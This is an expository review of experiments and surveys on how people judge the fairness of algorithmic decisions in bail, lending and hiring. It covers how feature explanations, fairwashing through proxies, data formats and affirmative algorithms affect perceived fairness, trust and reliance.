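In most of the studies so far, researchers told participants whether a model used gender or race. Someone who works with a real model, or is turned down because of one, is more likely to see an explanation of a single result, such as a chart of which features counted for and against a loan applicant. Many researchers hope explanations like this will help people notice unfair models.

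### Four ways to explain a prediction

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) had 160 American workers on Mechanical Turk read about software that helps judges make bail decisions by predicting who will reoffend. The researchers had trained a model on the Broward County data, using race, age, the degree of the charge, prior convictions and juvenile convictions.

Race had a small weight in this model. Being Black raised a defendant's estimated odds of reoffending by about 19%, enough to move an estimate from 50% to 54%. Race could therefore reverse the prediction only for people close to the 50% line, and the researchers found 23 such people among about 1,000 test cases. For half of the workers, the researchers used a corrected model, trained on data they had altered to remove the bias, in which race had almost no weight.

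Each worker judged six defendants, including two whose race had decided the original model's prediction. For each one, the worker guessed whether the defendant would reoffend, saw the model's prediction with an explanation, and then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the software had made the prediction fairly. Each worker saw only one kind of explanation.

| Explanation | What it showed | Example |
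|---|---|---|
| Influence | How much each feature counts in the model | Several plus signs beside "more than 10 prior convictions" |
| Demographic | How often people with each feature reoffended | 70% of people with more than 10 prior convictions reoffended |
| Sensitivity | Which changes would reverse the prediction | If Nolan had been "Caucasian", the software would have rated him unlikely to reoffend |
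| Case-based | What happened to people with identical features | Of 22 identical people, just over half reoffended |

The first two examples are only illustrations. The other two come from the experiment.

Workers rated the original model less fair than the corrected one. They also rated predictions that depended on race as less fair, and sensitivity explanations exposed this problem significantly better than influence explanations did. That makes sense, because only a sensitivity explanation shows directly that race decided the result, which one worker called "racial profiling".

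But this reaction depended on whether workers objected to using race. About a third (33.1%) considered race a fair feature or were neutral about it. They rated the original model about as fair as the corrected one, even when told that race had reversed a prediction. Among workers who considered race an unfair feature, being told this lowered ratings significantly.

Dodge and colleagues call these views "prior positions", but they asked about them after workers had judged all six defendants. Someone who had just read that race reversed a prediction might have become more hostile to its use. Only about 53 people accepted the use of race or were neutral, and they were spread over eight versions of the experiment, so each version had six or seven of them. Sensitivity explanations also appeared to be the best way to expose the original model's bias only after the researchers added views about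 race to the analysis. It is believable that people who object to the use of race rate predictions that depend on it as less fair, but it is less certain which explanation brings this out best.

Sensitivity explanations can also hide a model's use of race, because they mention race only when changing it would reverse the prediction. The original model added the same amount to every Black defendant's score, but in most cases the explanation listed only other features. One worker who saw such an explanation wrote that the reasoning was "so basic (no prior offenses) that it has to be fair", although the original model had also used race in that prediction.

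Some of the things that lowered the ratings were unrelated to race. Case-based explanations tended to get the lowest ratings, though the statistical evidence for this is weak. Workers complained that the identical cases were too few or too evenly split to justify a prediction. For 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of the identical people had done what the model predicted. An explanation made up of a row of plus signs doesn't show this uncertainty, so a model can look fairer when its explanation reveals less about how often it is wrong.

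### Words that point to gender

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) examined what people do after they see that a model relies on gender. They asked 600 people to read 14 short online biographies and decide, with a recommendation from an AI model each time, whether each one described a professor or a teacher. Participants earned a bonus of 5 pence per correct answer.

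A third of the participants saw only the recommendation. Another third also saw highlighted words from a model that relied on vocabulary about the job, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd". The remaining third saw the recommendation with highlighted words from a model that relied on gendered vocabulary, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife", and words that only correlate with gender, such as "dance" and "engineering".

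The researchers chose biographies on which the two models agreed, so everyone received the same 14 recommendations. Eight were correct. The six mistakes all followed the stereotype, as the models labelled three women professors as teachers and three male schoolteachers as professors.

Perceived fairness averaged 3.53 out of 5 among people who saw job-related words highlighted and 2.54 among people who saw gendered words highlighted. The models had made the same mistakes about the same people, so the difference came entirely from which words were highlighted. We can't tell whether the gendered words lowered opinions or the job-related words raised them, because the researchers did not ask the group that saw no explanations to rate fairness.

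In Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, people who saw gendered words also rejected more of the recommendations than people who saw job words, by 4.5 percentage points. But they were no better at picking out the wrong ones. Accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with job words and 58.0% with gendered words, and these differences could be due to chance. Accepting every recommendation would have scored 57%.

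The explanations did change how mistakes were split between women and men. Without explanations, participants wrongly labelled 41% of the women professors as teachers, compared with 22% of the men. Showing participants gendered words cut this gap from 19 percentage points to about 10, while showing them job words widened it. The gap narrowed partly because people mislabelled fewer women professors, and partly because they mislabelled more men. Participants who saw gendered words were more likely to call a woman a professor, whether or not she was one. This is an improvement if fairness means equal error rates, but a strange one, because participants hadn't become better at recognising mistakes.

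Participants who gave the lowest fairness ratings rejected 52% of the recommendations, and those who gave the highest rejected 31%. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest that perceived unfairness leads people to reject an AI system's recommendations. That may be right, but participants rated fairness only after finishing the task, so some who had rejected half the recommendations may have called the model unfair to justify their decisions.

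### When the explanation leaves gender out

Suppose a lender's model deducts points from women, and nearly all the applicants from certain colleges are women. An explanation based on college instead of gender would account for most of the model's decisions almost as well. A reader who sees only college names in the explanation may never think about gender.

This can happen unintentionally, because a blind model can discriminate through proxies, but it can also be deliberate. Schoeffer and colleagues cite work by Lakkaraju and Bastani, who constructed misleading explanations by exploiting correlations between sensitive features and ones that seem acceptable. Researchers call this practice "fairwashing". In the professor and teacher experiment, job words were rated a point higher than gendered words for the same recommendations, which suggests what a company could gain from fairwashing.

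In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested how 350 Americans responded when a seemingly innocent feature, an applicant's college, could hint at gender. They took real loans from the lending website Prosper and gave each borrower an invented gender and college, so that women repaid late more often. Participants then judged ten applicants with the help of a model, which predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw the college instead, which was sometimes a women's college. More than half of each group also saw a chart of how much each feature counted for or against the applicant.

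Participants who saw a chart that included gender rated the model significantly less fair to different genders than people without a chart did. A chart that included the college made no significant difference, even though the predictions were just as unequal. Several participants took the weights as information about the colleges. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college."

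The comparison is a little unfair to the participants who saw colleges, because they had to judge whether the model was fair to different genders without knowing anyone's gender. But people who use a blind model at work are often in the same position.

Goyal and colleagues next told everyone that the model had accepted women at about two-thirds the rate of men. Some of the people who had seen colleges were also told which ones mostly women attended, and they rated the model less fair than before. Among those who had seen colleges but weren't told this, ratings fell only for people who had charts. One participant suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but still didn't know how to tell from the charts whether the model was discriminating.

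Participants who noticed the model's bias did not necessarily correct for it. Charts led participants to approve fewer women than people without charts did, even when the chart displayed gender and participants called the model unfair. In Schoeffer and colleagues' study, gendered words had nearly the opposite effect, pushing people towards the less stereotyped answer.

The difference between the two kinds of explanation may account for this. The explanations for the biographies showed only gendered words, so a sceptical participant saw nothing else that could justify the recommendation. The loan charts mixed gender with ordinary features such as employment and the size of the loan, so participants could add up the points against a woman without asking how many came from her gender. One participant agreed that a woman would repay late, citing "more negatives than positives", although the positives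 would have outweighed the negatives without gender.

Participants with charts approved more women once they knew about the bias, but they treated men and women no more equally than people who had received neither charts nor warnings. This suggests that adding both charts and warnings would do little to make a lender's decisions fairer.

### Text or scatterplot

The form of an explanation can matter as well as its content. In a 2021 experiment, Van Berkel and colleagues asked people to decide whether features such as age, prior convictions and loan amount belonged in a model that predicts reoffending or loan repayment. Half saw the data for each feature as a written summary and half as a scatterplot. They analysed the answers of 75 participants, after excluding five who had misunderstood the instructions.

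In the lending scenario, replacing the scatterplot with text more than halved the odds that a participant would include age and roughly doubled the odds that they would include the loan amount. Participants also rated each feature's fairness from 0 to 100. These ratings closely matched their votes, averaging 77 for features they included and 25 for features they left out.

Some participants may not have understood the scatterplots, which one called "incredibly difficult for me to decipher". People who cannot read the data have to rely on their general impression of a feature, but this does not explain why text made people view the loan amount more favourably and age less favourably. A written summary might draw more attention to what a feature is, which would help features with an obvious connection to lending.

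The researchers also varied whether participants could see who had gone on to reoffend or repay their loan. Seeing these outcomes made people less willing to include features in the reoffending model but made no difference for loans. By contrast, one participant in the group's earlier chat-room study had kept race because "the chart doesn't lie".

The results reveal little about gender and race, because participants could use these two features only to filter the data on age. The lending data also had no ages, so the researchers invented them from borrowers' incomes, and participants who looked for a link between age and repayment were in effect looking at income. Still, if changing the format can reverse which features people prefer, the percentages in surveys about features depend partly on how the researchers displayed those features.

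Women gave lower fairness ratings than men, with an average of 53 compared with 65. People with more education also gave lower ratings. So did people who scored higher on a test of reading graphs, which suggests that the low ratings did not come only from confusion.

### Which features people would check

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, let people without AI expertise choose which features to examine. They recruited 30 people of ten nationalities for individual sessions of almost two hours, and analysed 26 of the sessions. Most participants were under 40, and all but one had a degree. They thought aloud while exploring a model that used 20 features from a German dataset to rate people's credit as good or bad.

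Participants picked the features they considered crucial for assessing the model's fairness, then chose a way to measure fairness for each. A participant who picked gender therefore wanted to check whether the model's results discriminated by gender, and was not saying whether the model should use gender.

Of the 26 participants, 21 picked gender, 21 picked whether the applicant was a foreign worker, and 20 picked age. Sixteen explained that such features had nothing to do with repaying a loan. One objected to age discrimination because decisions "should be based on whether or not they can pay back the loan". In the bail surveys, people who considered a feature irrelevant usually thought the model shouldn't use it. In this study, participants who considered a feature irrelevant mostly wanted to guard against discrimination. These demands differ because a model that doesn't use gender can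 still reject more women.

Three of the 26 participants said that the model should leave out features such as gender, foreign-worker status or how long someone had lived at their address. The four people whom Luo and colleagues excluded entirely thought that a fair model is simply one that uses the right evidence of ability to repay, and they deliberately disregarded features such as gender. The researchers set all these opinions aside for being about what goes into a model rather than its results. That is reasonable for their purposes, but the analysis therefore understates how many people want sensitive features left out.

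The participants' choice of measures may also reflect a continuing wish for blindness. The most popular measure was counterfactual fairness, with 31 of 128 choices. As the researchers defined it, a model passes if changing one feature, such as age, and keeping all the others the same would not change the result. A model that doesn't receive age passes this test automatically, however badly it treats young people through other features. Dodge and colleagues' sensitivity explanations applied the same test to race. Nobody chose equal outcomes, the measure that best matched most people's answers in Srivastava and colleagues' experiment.

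Participants cared about many features besides those that discrimination law protects. They picked about six features each on average, whereas AI experts who work with this dataset often check only age, gender and foreign-worker status. All but one participant combined these with other features. For example, 15 picked whether the applicant had given a telephone number, which one of them called "just nonsense". Twelve picked the number of dependents, and ten picked the purpose of the loan, some because they thought a lender shouldn't prejudge people's reasons for borrowing. The amount of credit was the only feature that nobody picked.

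Gender, age and foreign-worker status usually ranked higher than the other features, but eight participants put the telephone number in their top three, even though no law protects people without telephones. As in Kiviat's survey about insurance and lending, people seem to object when they can't see a sensible connection between a feature and the decision, even if the feature has no history of discrimination.

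Participants also accepted little unfairness. Those who applied counterfactual fairness to age tolerated a deviation of 6% on average, while a common American legal benchmark allows 20%. But it was easy to be strict in this exercise, because participants did not have to give up any accuracy. In Mourali and colleagues' experiments, support for treating groups equally fell sharply as it required giving up more accuracy.

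### Whether to reveal sensitive attributes

Showing an applicant's race or gender can help people notice discrimination, but it also gives prejudiced people information they can use to discriminate. Participants raised this second concern in *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 777 Americans about automated decisions on prison sentences, hiring, mortgages and health insurance.

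In this survey, "disclosure" referred to whether an employee could work out sensitive facts from the model, such as whether a certain person's record was in its training data. It did not refer to explanations. Participants had to choose between a system that leaks less and one that is less biased.

| Decision | Sensitive information | Preferred less bias | Preferred more privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
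| Hiring | Criminal record | 76% | 24% |
| Prison sentence | Wealth | 63% | 37% |
| Mortgage | Belonging to a minority | 40% | 60% |
| Health insurance | Mental health problems | 46% | 54% |

The preference for less bias was statistically significant for hiring and prison sentences. The majorities for privacy were too small to show a clear preference, but answers about mortgages and insurance differed significantly from answers about hiring and prison sentences.

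The kind of information probably explains much of this. Some participants thought employers ought to know about criminal records anyway, so a leak would do little harm. In the mortgage scenario, several expected revealing who belonged to a minority to lead to discrimination. One wanted to keep such details private so that clients "have a fair chance at obtaining the loan". For people who think this way, choosing between privacy and fairness makes little sense, because privacy helps keep the decision fair.

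The percentages don't measure how people would weigh privacy against racial or gender bias, because Bosri and colleagues used brunettes as a stand-in and described a biased system as one that favours them. They chose the mild word "favours" because harsher wording might have pushed participants towards the answer that sounded most respectable. Many people would presumably give up more privacy to prevent racism than to prevent favouritism towards brunettes.

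Participants were less worried about facts about a whole group. Some saw a benefit in knowing how many women were in a hiring model's training data, since this could help the company monitor its own fairness, but others feared that such figures would reinforce stereotypes. A lender could similarly publish its approval rates for men and women without showing its staff any applicant's gender. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, though, learning the approval rates did not change the opinions of people who had seen only colleges and no charts unless they also learned which colleges were for women.

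## Models that favour marginalised groups, and who supports them

A court or lender can use an affirmative algorithm, which openly favours marginalised groups, instead of hiding race and gender from its staff. Scholars have proposed, for example, lowering the risk scores of defendants from groups that police have patrolled too heavily, and designing lending programmes to make up for past housing discrimination. Lima and colleagues asked Americans about affirmative algorithms in two experiments, one on hiring and one on bail.

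### Four descriptions of a model

Participants read about an algorithm that had learned from past human decisions. In the hiring experiment, it scored applicants on their CVs and cover letters and recommended whom to interview. In the bail experiment, it scored defendants on their charges and criminal records and recommended whom to release.

The researchers then randomly assigned people to read one of three further descriptions of the algorithm, or none. Some read that it favoured "members of demographic groups that have been historically discriminated against", so that among applicants with similar qualifications, or defendants with similar records, it recommended members of those groups more often. Others read the same about historically favoured groups, and others read that the algorithm treated all groups alike. The descriptions did not name any specific group or use the words "affirmative"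 and "discriminatory".

They recruited 598 participants for hiring and 595 for bail through Prolific, or about 150 per version. Two-thirds were white, and on average they leaned slightly liberal. Participants rated the algorithm's fairness and their trust in it from 0 to 6, and its objectivity and their support for it from −3 to 3. The table shows how many points lower each version scored than equal treatment.

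| Version | Hiring: fairness | Hiring: support | Bail: fairness | Bail: support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more said | 0.67 | 0.59 | 1.14 | 0.81 |
| Favours marginalised groups | 1.22 | 0.94 | 1.99 | 1.71 |
| Favours privileged groups | 2.11 | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.08 |

People rated equal treatment highest in both settings. The version they read accounted for about 19% of the variation in fairness ratings for hiring and 24% for bail, which is a lot given that the versions differed by only two sentences. People also rated equal treatment clearly fairer than the algorithm they were told nothing more about, so they evidently don't assume equal treatment, least of all in bail.

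Equal treatment here meant only that people with similar records had the same chance of a good result. Participants were not told that such a model can still produce unequal results.

In hiring, people rated the affirmative algorithm 0.9 points fairer than the one that favoured privileged groups. In bail the difference was only 0.25 points, which could be due to chance. Lima and colleagues suggest that people accept priority for some groups in hiring because applicants compete for the same job, while reoffending depends more on the individual's choices. But competition could just as well make priority harder to accept, since interviewing one applicant can mean another doesn't get an interview, whereas releasing one defendant doesn't put another in jail. Familiarity may matter more, because Americans have argued about affirmative action in employment for decades and few have heard of it in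 bail. In the bail case, people may also have thought about the victims of any defendant who reoffends.

### Politics in hiring, race in bail

In the hiring experiment, more liberal participants trusted and supported the affirmative algorithm more, and rated the one that favoured privileged groups worse. The difference in support between those two algorithms grew by 0.55 points with each step towards the liberal end of a five-point scale. Politics made no detectable difference to views of equal treatment.

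Lima and colleagues conclude that conservatives thought the affirmative algorithm was as unfair as the one that favoured privileged groups. This fits their estimates, in which the most conservative participants gave both algorithms about the same fairness rating, while the most liberal participants' ratings of the two differed by about 1.5 points.

They also conclude that liberals rated the affirmative algorithm as positively as equal treatment. This is harder to accept, because the difference in rated fairness between the two barely changed with participants' politics. The estimates imply that even the most liberal participants rated equal treatment about 1.2 points fairer than the affirmative algorithm and supported it about 0.7 points more. Liberals differed from conservatives mainly in how much worse they thought it was to favour the privileged.

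In the bail experiment, the clear divide was between white participants and everyone else. Participants who weren't white rated the affirmative algorithm 0.79 points fairer than white participants did, and their support for it was 0.94 points higher. The two groups did not differ significantly on any other version. Here too, Lima and colleagues write that racial minorities favoured the affirmative algorithm as much as equal treatment, but their averages again imply a gap. Participants who weren't white rated equal treatment about 1.4 points fairer than the affirmative algorithm, compared with about 2.3 points for white participants.

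Only about 50 people in each version of the bail experiment weren't white, and perhaps 20 of those were Black. Asian participants' views of the affirmative algorithm seemed closer to Black participants' views than to white participants', but the groups were too small for a reliable comparison.

These results are weaker evidence than they appear that Americans divide by politics over hiring and by race over bail, because a divide can reach statistical significance in one experiment and miss it in another by chance. The political divide in bail ran in the same direction as in hiring but was weaker. In hiring, non-white participants also supported the affirmative algorithm more than white participants did, by 0.49 points, and the difference between that and the 0.94 points in bail could easily be due to chance. The contrast between hiring and bail is more convincing for trust and objectivity,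 where the racial difference was about one point in bail and close to zero in hiring.

### Whom participants had in mind

The descriptions didn't name any groups, so Lima and colleagues asked participants which groups they consider historically marginalised in their country. One of the researchers sorted the written answers into categories, and the table shows the four most common.

| Group named | Hiring | Bail |
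|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic minorities | 79% | 84% |
| Women (or, occasionally, men) | 31% | 15% |
| LGBTQ+ people | 15% | 10% |
| People with low incomes | 10% | 21% |

All four differences between the settings are statistically significant, so the decision people had just read about affected which groups they thought of. People rating an affirmative algorithm for hiring are more likely to be picturing women, and people rating one for bail are more likely to be picturing the poor.

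Liberals named more groups. Each step towards the liberal end of the scale multiplied the odds of naming a racial minority by about 1.6 in hiring and 1.5 in bail, and the pattern was similar for women and LGBTQ+ people. Lima and colleagues' regression shows no such link for people with low incomes in either experiment, although they write that there was one in hiring. In the bail experiment, white participants were less likely than others to name racial minorities. Men were less likely to name women in both experiments.

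Lima and colleagues think these differences help explain the disagreement about affirmative algorithms. They draw on Kurt Gray and Samuel Pratt's psychological theory that people judge an act by whether it harms a vulnerable victim, and so disagree about morals when they disagree about who is vulnerable. On this account, a person who sees no group as marginalised has no reason to think that favouring one corrects an injustice.

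The account is reasonable, but the analysis does not test it directly. Liberals named more groups and were more supportive in the hiring experiment, but the analysis doesn't show that the individuals who named more groups were the ones who gave more support. The bail results also count against a simple version of the theory. In that experiment, 84% of people named a racial minority, yet on average participants thought the affirmative algorithm about as unfair as one that favoured the privileged. Many of them must believe that a group has suffered discrimination and still not want a bail model to favour it. The question also asked about *historically* marginalised groups, so a participant could answer "Black Americans" while believing that the injustice is mostly over.

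### Reading about injustice first

Before the description of the algorithm, a third of participants read two paragraphs about discrimination in hiring or bail. The bail version explained that courts had long kept members of marginalised groups in custody while releasing members of privileged groups, and that some people "are still more likely to be kept in custody". These participants then rated how fair such decisions are in their country. Another third gave the same rating without reading the paragraphs, and the rest did neither.

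The researchers expected the paragraphs to raise support for affirmative algorithms, since favouring a group makes most sense if that group has been treated badly. But they found no significant effect on ratings of any algorithm in either experiment.

In hiring, the paragraphs may not have changed what people believed. Participants who read them thought hiring procedures were slightly less fair, but their overall view of hiring was not significantly different. Lima and colleagues also recruited this group a week after the others, so assignment to the groups was not entirely random.

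The bail experiment is a better test because all its participants took part over the same period, and the paragraphs lowered ratings of how fair bail decisions are by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale. Those who read them still judged the affirmative algorithm much as everyone else did. With only about 50 people in each combination of text and algorithm, the experiment could have missed a half-point change in their judgements, but probably not a two-point change.

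Lima and colleagues suggest that stories about personal experience might be more effective than a general account of injustice, because other research has found that such stories can narrow political disagreements.

### Correcting an error or giving priority

Nyarko and colleagues found in 2021 that reading a short argument for using race in a bail tool changed people's opinions of the tool by about two points, on a scale of similar length. In both studies, Americans were told about injustice in the courts, but only the 2021 study changed their opinions of an algorithm that would help the victims.

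One possible explanation is that people accept using race to correct an error but not to give someone priority. In the argument that Nyarko and colleagues used, race corrected a race-blind tool's mistake about Black defendants. Lima and colleagues' participants read about similar defendants and an algorithm that preferred some of them. As far as participants could tell, no one had misjudged these defendants, so the algorithm seemed to be giving some of them priority.

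The same model can fit both descriptions. Suppose a Black man and a white man each have three arrests, but some of the Black man's were for trivial offences. His real risk is 20%, the white man's is 30%, and the court detains anyone at 25% or above. A model that uses race correctly releases the Black man and detains the white man. It can accurately be described as releasing the man who poses less risk, or as favouring the man from the marginalised group when two defendants have similar records. If the hypothesis is right, most people would accept the model if they heard the first description and reject it if they heard the second.

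The hypothesis is untested, and the two studies differ in other ways that could account for the results:

- Nyarko and colleagues named Black defendants, while Lima and colleagues left participants to imagine the groups. Earlier research on affirmative action found that people support it more for some groups, such as disabled people, than for others.
- Nyarko and colleagues attributed their argument to experts who wanted the tool to use race. Lima and colleagues' paragraphs described a problem without recommending a solution.
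- Lima and colleagues wrote that the algorithm "was found to be" favouring a group, which sounds like an audit that has uncovered a fault. People may object less to a model that does this by design.
- One study asked people to choose between two tools, and the other asked them to rate a single one.

An experiment could separate the first two explanations, the reason for using race and the naming of the group, by holding everything else constant. All participants would read that experts had deliberately designed a bail model to use group membership, and that compared with a model that ignores it, this one releases more people from one group without changing how many released defendants reoffend. The experiment would need to hold reoffending constant because participants would otherwise expect a model that corrects an error to also make better predictions.

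The researchers would then randomly vary the explanation participants read and the name used for the group. Half would read that police often arrest members of the group for minor offences, so their records make them look riskier than they are. The other half would read that members pose the same risk as others with similar records, and that the model gives them priority because courts have treated them unfairly in the past. Within each half, some would read about "Black defendants" and others about "historically marginalised groups". All participants would rate the model's fairness and then choose between it and the blind model, so that the researchers could compare the answers with both earlier studies. Finally, the researchers would check that participants had understood whether the defendants posed the same risk.

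If the reason matters, people should prefer the model that corrects an error whether or not they know which group it helps. If naming the group matters, both models should get higher ratings when people are told the group is Black defendants, at least among those who think Black defendants are treated unfairly. If neither matters, the experts or the format of the question become more likely explanations. Given how much ratings varied in Lima and colleagues' experiments, detecting a half-point difference between two versions would take about 160 people in each. Detecting whether naming the group changes the reason's effect by half a point would take about twice as many.

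### Politics and experience in judgments of features

Conservatives give less support to affirmative hiring algorithms, but in a 2022 survey about bail by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, they objected less to a model that uses race. The survey asked 329 Americans to rate how fair it would be to use each of eight features, from 1 to 7, and compared the answers by politics, demographics and experience of the courts. The researchers deliberately recruited conservatives, who are scarce on survey platforms, and people who had been crime victims, jurors or prisoners.

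The table gives the estimated differences in rating, with the other characteristics held constant. Those marked with an asterisk could be due to chance.

| Feature | Very conservative compared with very liberal | Has attended a bail hearing compared with has not |
|---|---|---|
| Juvenile misdemeanours | +1.6 | −0.7 |
| Juvenile felonies | +1.4 | −0.8 |
| Age | +0.9 | +0.1* |
| Number of prior offences | +0.8 | −0.3* |
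| Description of current charge | +0.8 | 0.0* |
| Degree of current charge | +0.8 | −0.1* |
| Race | +0.8 | −0.1* |
| Gender | +0.4* | 0.0* |

Conservatives were more accepting of nearly every feature, including race. Gender was the only one with no significant link to politics. But people of all political views ranked the features in almost the same order, and hardly anyone favoured using race. For a young woman of colour without a degree or any experience of the courts, the estimated fairness rating of race is 1.1 if she is very liberal and 1.8 if she is very conservative, both of which mean she thinks using it is clearly unfair.

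Liberals objected slightly more to race as a feature, but in the hiring experiment they objected less to an algorithm that favoured marginalised groups. These views are consistent if people assume, as Nyarko and colleagues suspect they do, that a bail model will use race against Black defendants. Someone with that worry could reasonably want race kept out of an ordinary model but accept one that favours marginalised groups. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues offer a more general explanation for the political difference: conservatives tend to attribute crime to individual choices and liberals to social conditions. A liberal might therefore see a juvenile record as a sign of a bad start in life, while a conservative might see it as a sign of character.

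Whether people had attended a bail hearing was related only to their views of juvenile records. The researchers suggest that people may learn at a hearing that courts often keep such records confidential. They did not ask in what role people had attended, and a defendant's mother might well draw different lessons from a prosecutor. Only 48 people had attended a hearing, which is enough to detect a large difference of opinion about race or gender but not a small one.

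In the 2022 survey, participants' own race made no detectable difference to how they rated race as a feature, whereas in the bail experiment by Lima and colleagues, non-white participants were clearly more favourable to the affirmative algorithm. Perhaps people of different races agree that an ordinary model should leave race out but disagree about a model that is described as helping a particular group. However, the 2022 survey had only about 19 Black participants, too few to show much about what Black Americans think. Men rated the use of race about a quarter of a point fairer than others did, but the analysis included 80 such comparisons. About four would look significant by chance alone, and this could easily be one of them.

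### Gender and self-interest

Earlier research found that women support affirmative action more than men do. Lima and colleagues found no significant effect of gender on how people rated the different algorithms, even in hiring, where many participants had women in mind. The largest difference was in the hiring experiment, where men rated equal treatment 0.65 points fairer than other participants did. Two other experiments found something similar, which makes the difference less likely to be chance.

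Utz (2024), in *How Gender and Type of Algorithmic Group Discrimination Influence Ratings of Algorithmic Decision Making*, expected people to judge algorithms less harshly when they favour their own group. In the first experiment, 594 people imagined applying for a bank loan and saw how often the bank's algorithm mistakenly gave loans to people who couldn't repay. In one version, the rate was 8.4% for women and 8.3% for men. In another, it was 6.2% for women and 10.8% for men, which favoured men. A third version favoured married people over single people. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the algorithm disadvantages certain groups.

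| | Treats women and men alike | Favours men | Favours married people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's average | 4.49 | 5.20 | 4.90 |
| Women's average | 5.00 | 5.06 | 5.47 |

Men and women agreed about the algorithm that favoured men, but women thought the one that treated both alike was more discriminatory than men did, and nearly as discriminatory as the biased one. The pattern was the same in a second experiment with a wider gap between men and women, though the difference was statistically clear only among people who had understood the figures. Utz suggests that women expect algorithms to disadvantage women. If so, women may not believe a bank or employer that claims to treat everyone equally. Men's higher ratings for equal treatment in Lima and colleagues' hiring experiment could then partly reflect greater trust rather than a different idea of fairness.

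The figures in the first experiment were confusing, however. Only 47% of the people who saw the algorithm that favoured men could identify this afterwards, and 29% thought it favoured women. A higher rate of mistaken loans is also a questionable benefit, since people who can't repay end up in debt.

These studies offer little evidence that self-interest explains which models people support. In Utz's first experiment, single people did not rate the algorithm that favoured married people as significantly more discriminatory than married people did. In the 2022 bail survey, women's and men's views on the use of gender did not differ detectably. The main exception is the racial divide over affirmative bail algorithms, which could come as much from people's knowledge of how courts treat their own community as from hope of benefiting.

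### Outside the United States

Evidence from other countries is scarce, and none of it repeats the comparison that Lima and colleagues made. The closest is a Dutch survey by Theo Araujo and colleagues, summarised by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, on automated decisions in health, the media and justice. Respondents' beliefs about equality were significantly linked to how fair they thought the decisions were, while their age, gender and education were not. This resembles the American finding that values matter more than most demographic characteristics, but the Dutch respondents judged automated decisions in general, not a model that used race or favoured a group. The medical survey in 43 countries and the Dutch survey on insurance pricing, both described earlier, covered what goes into a decision, not whether anyone should get priority.

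People in other countries would probably answer differently. About four in five of Lima and colleagues' participants named a racial or ethnic minority as marginalised, and many of them were thinking of Black or Native Americans. People in a country with a different history would think of other groups. Lima and colleagues also think their affirmative algorithm would probably be illegal in the United States since the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on university admissions, whereas European Union law takes more account of existing and past disadvantage and might allow it. American political parties have argued over affirmative action for decades, so the link between politics and support could be weaker in a country where the parties don't disagree about it.
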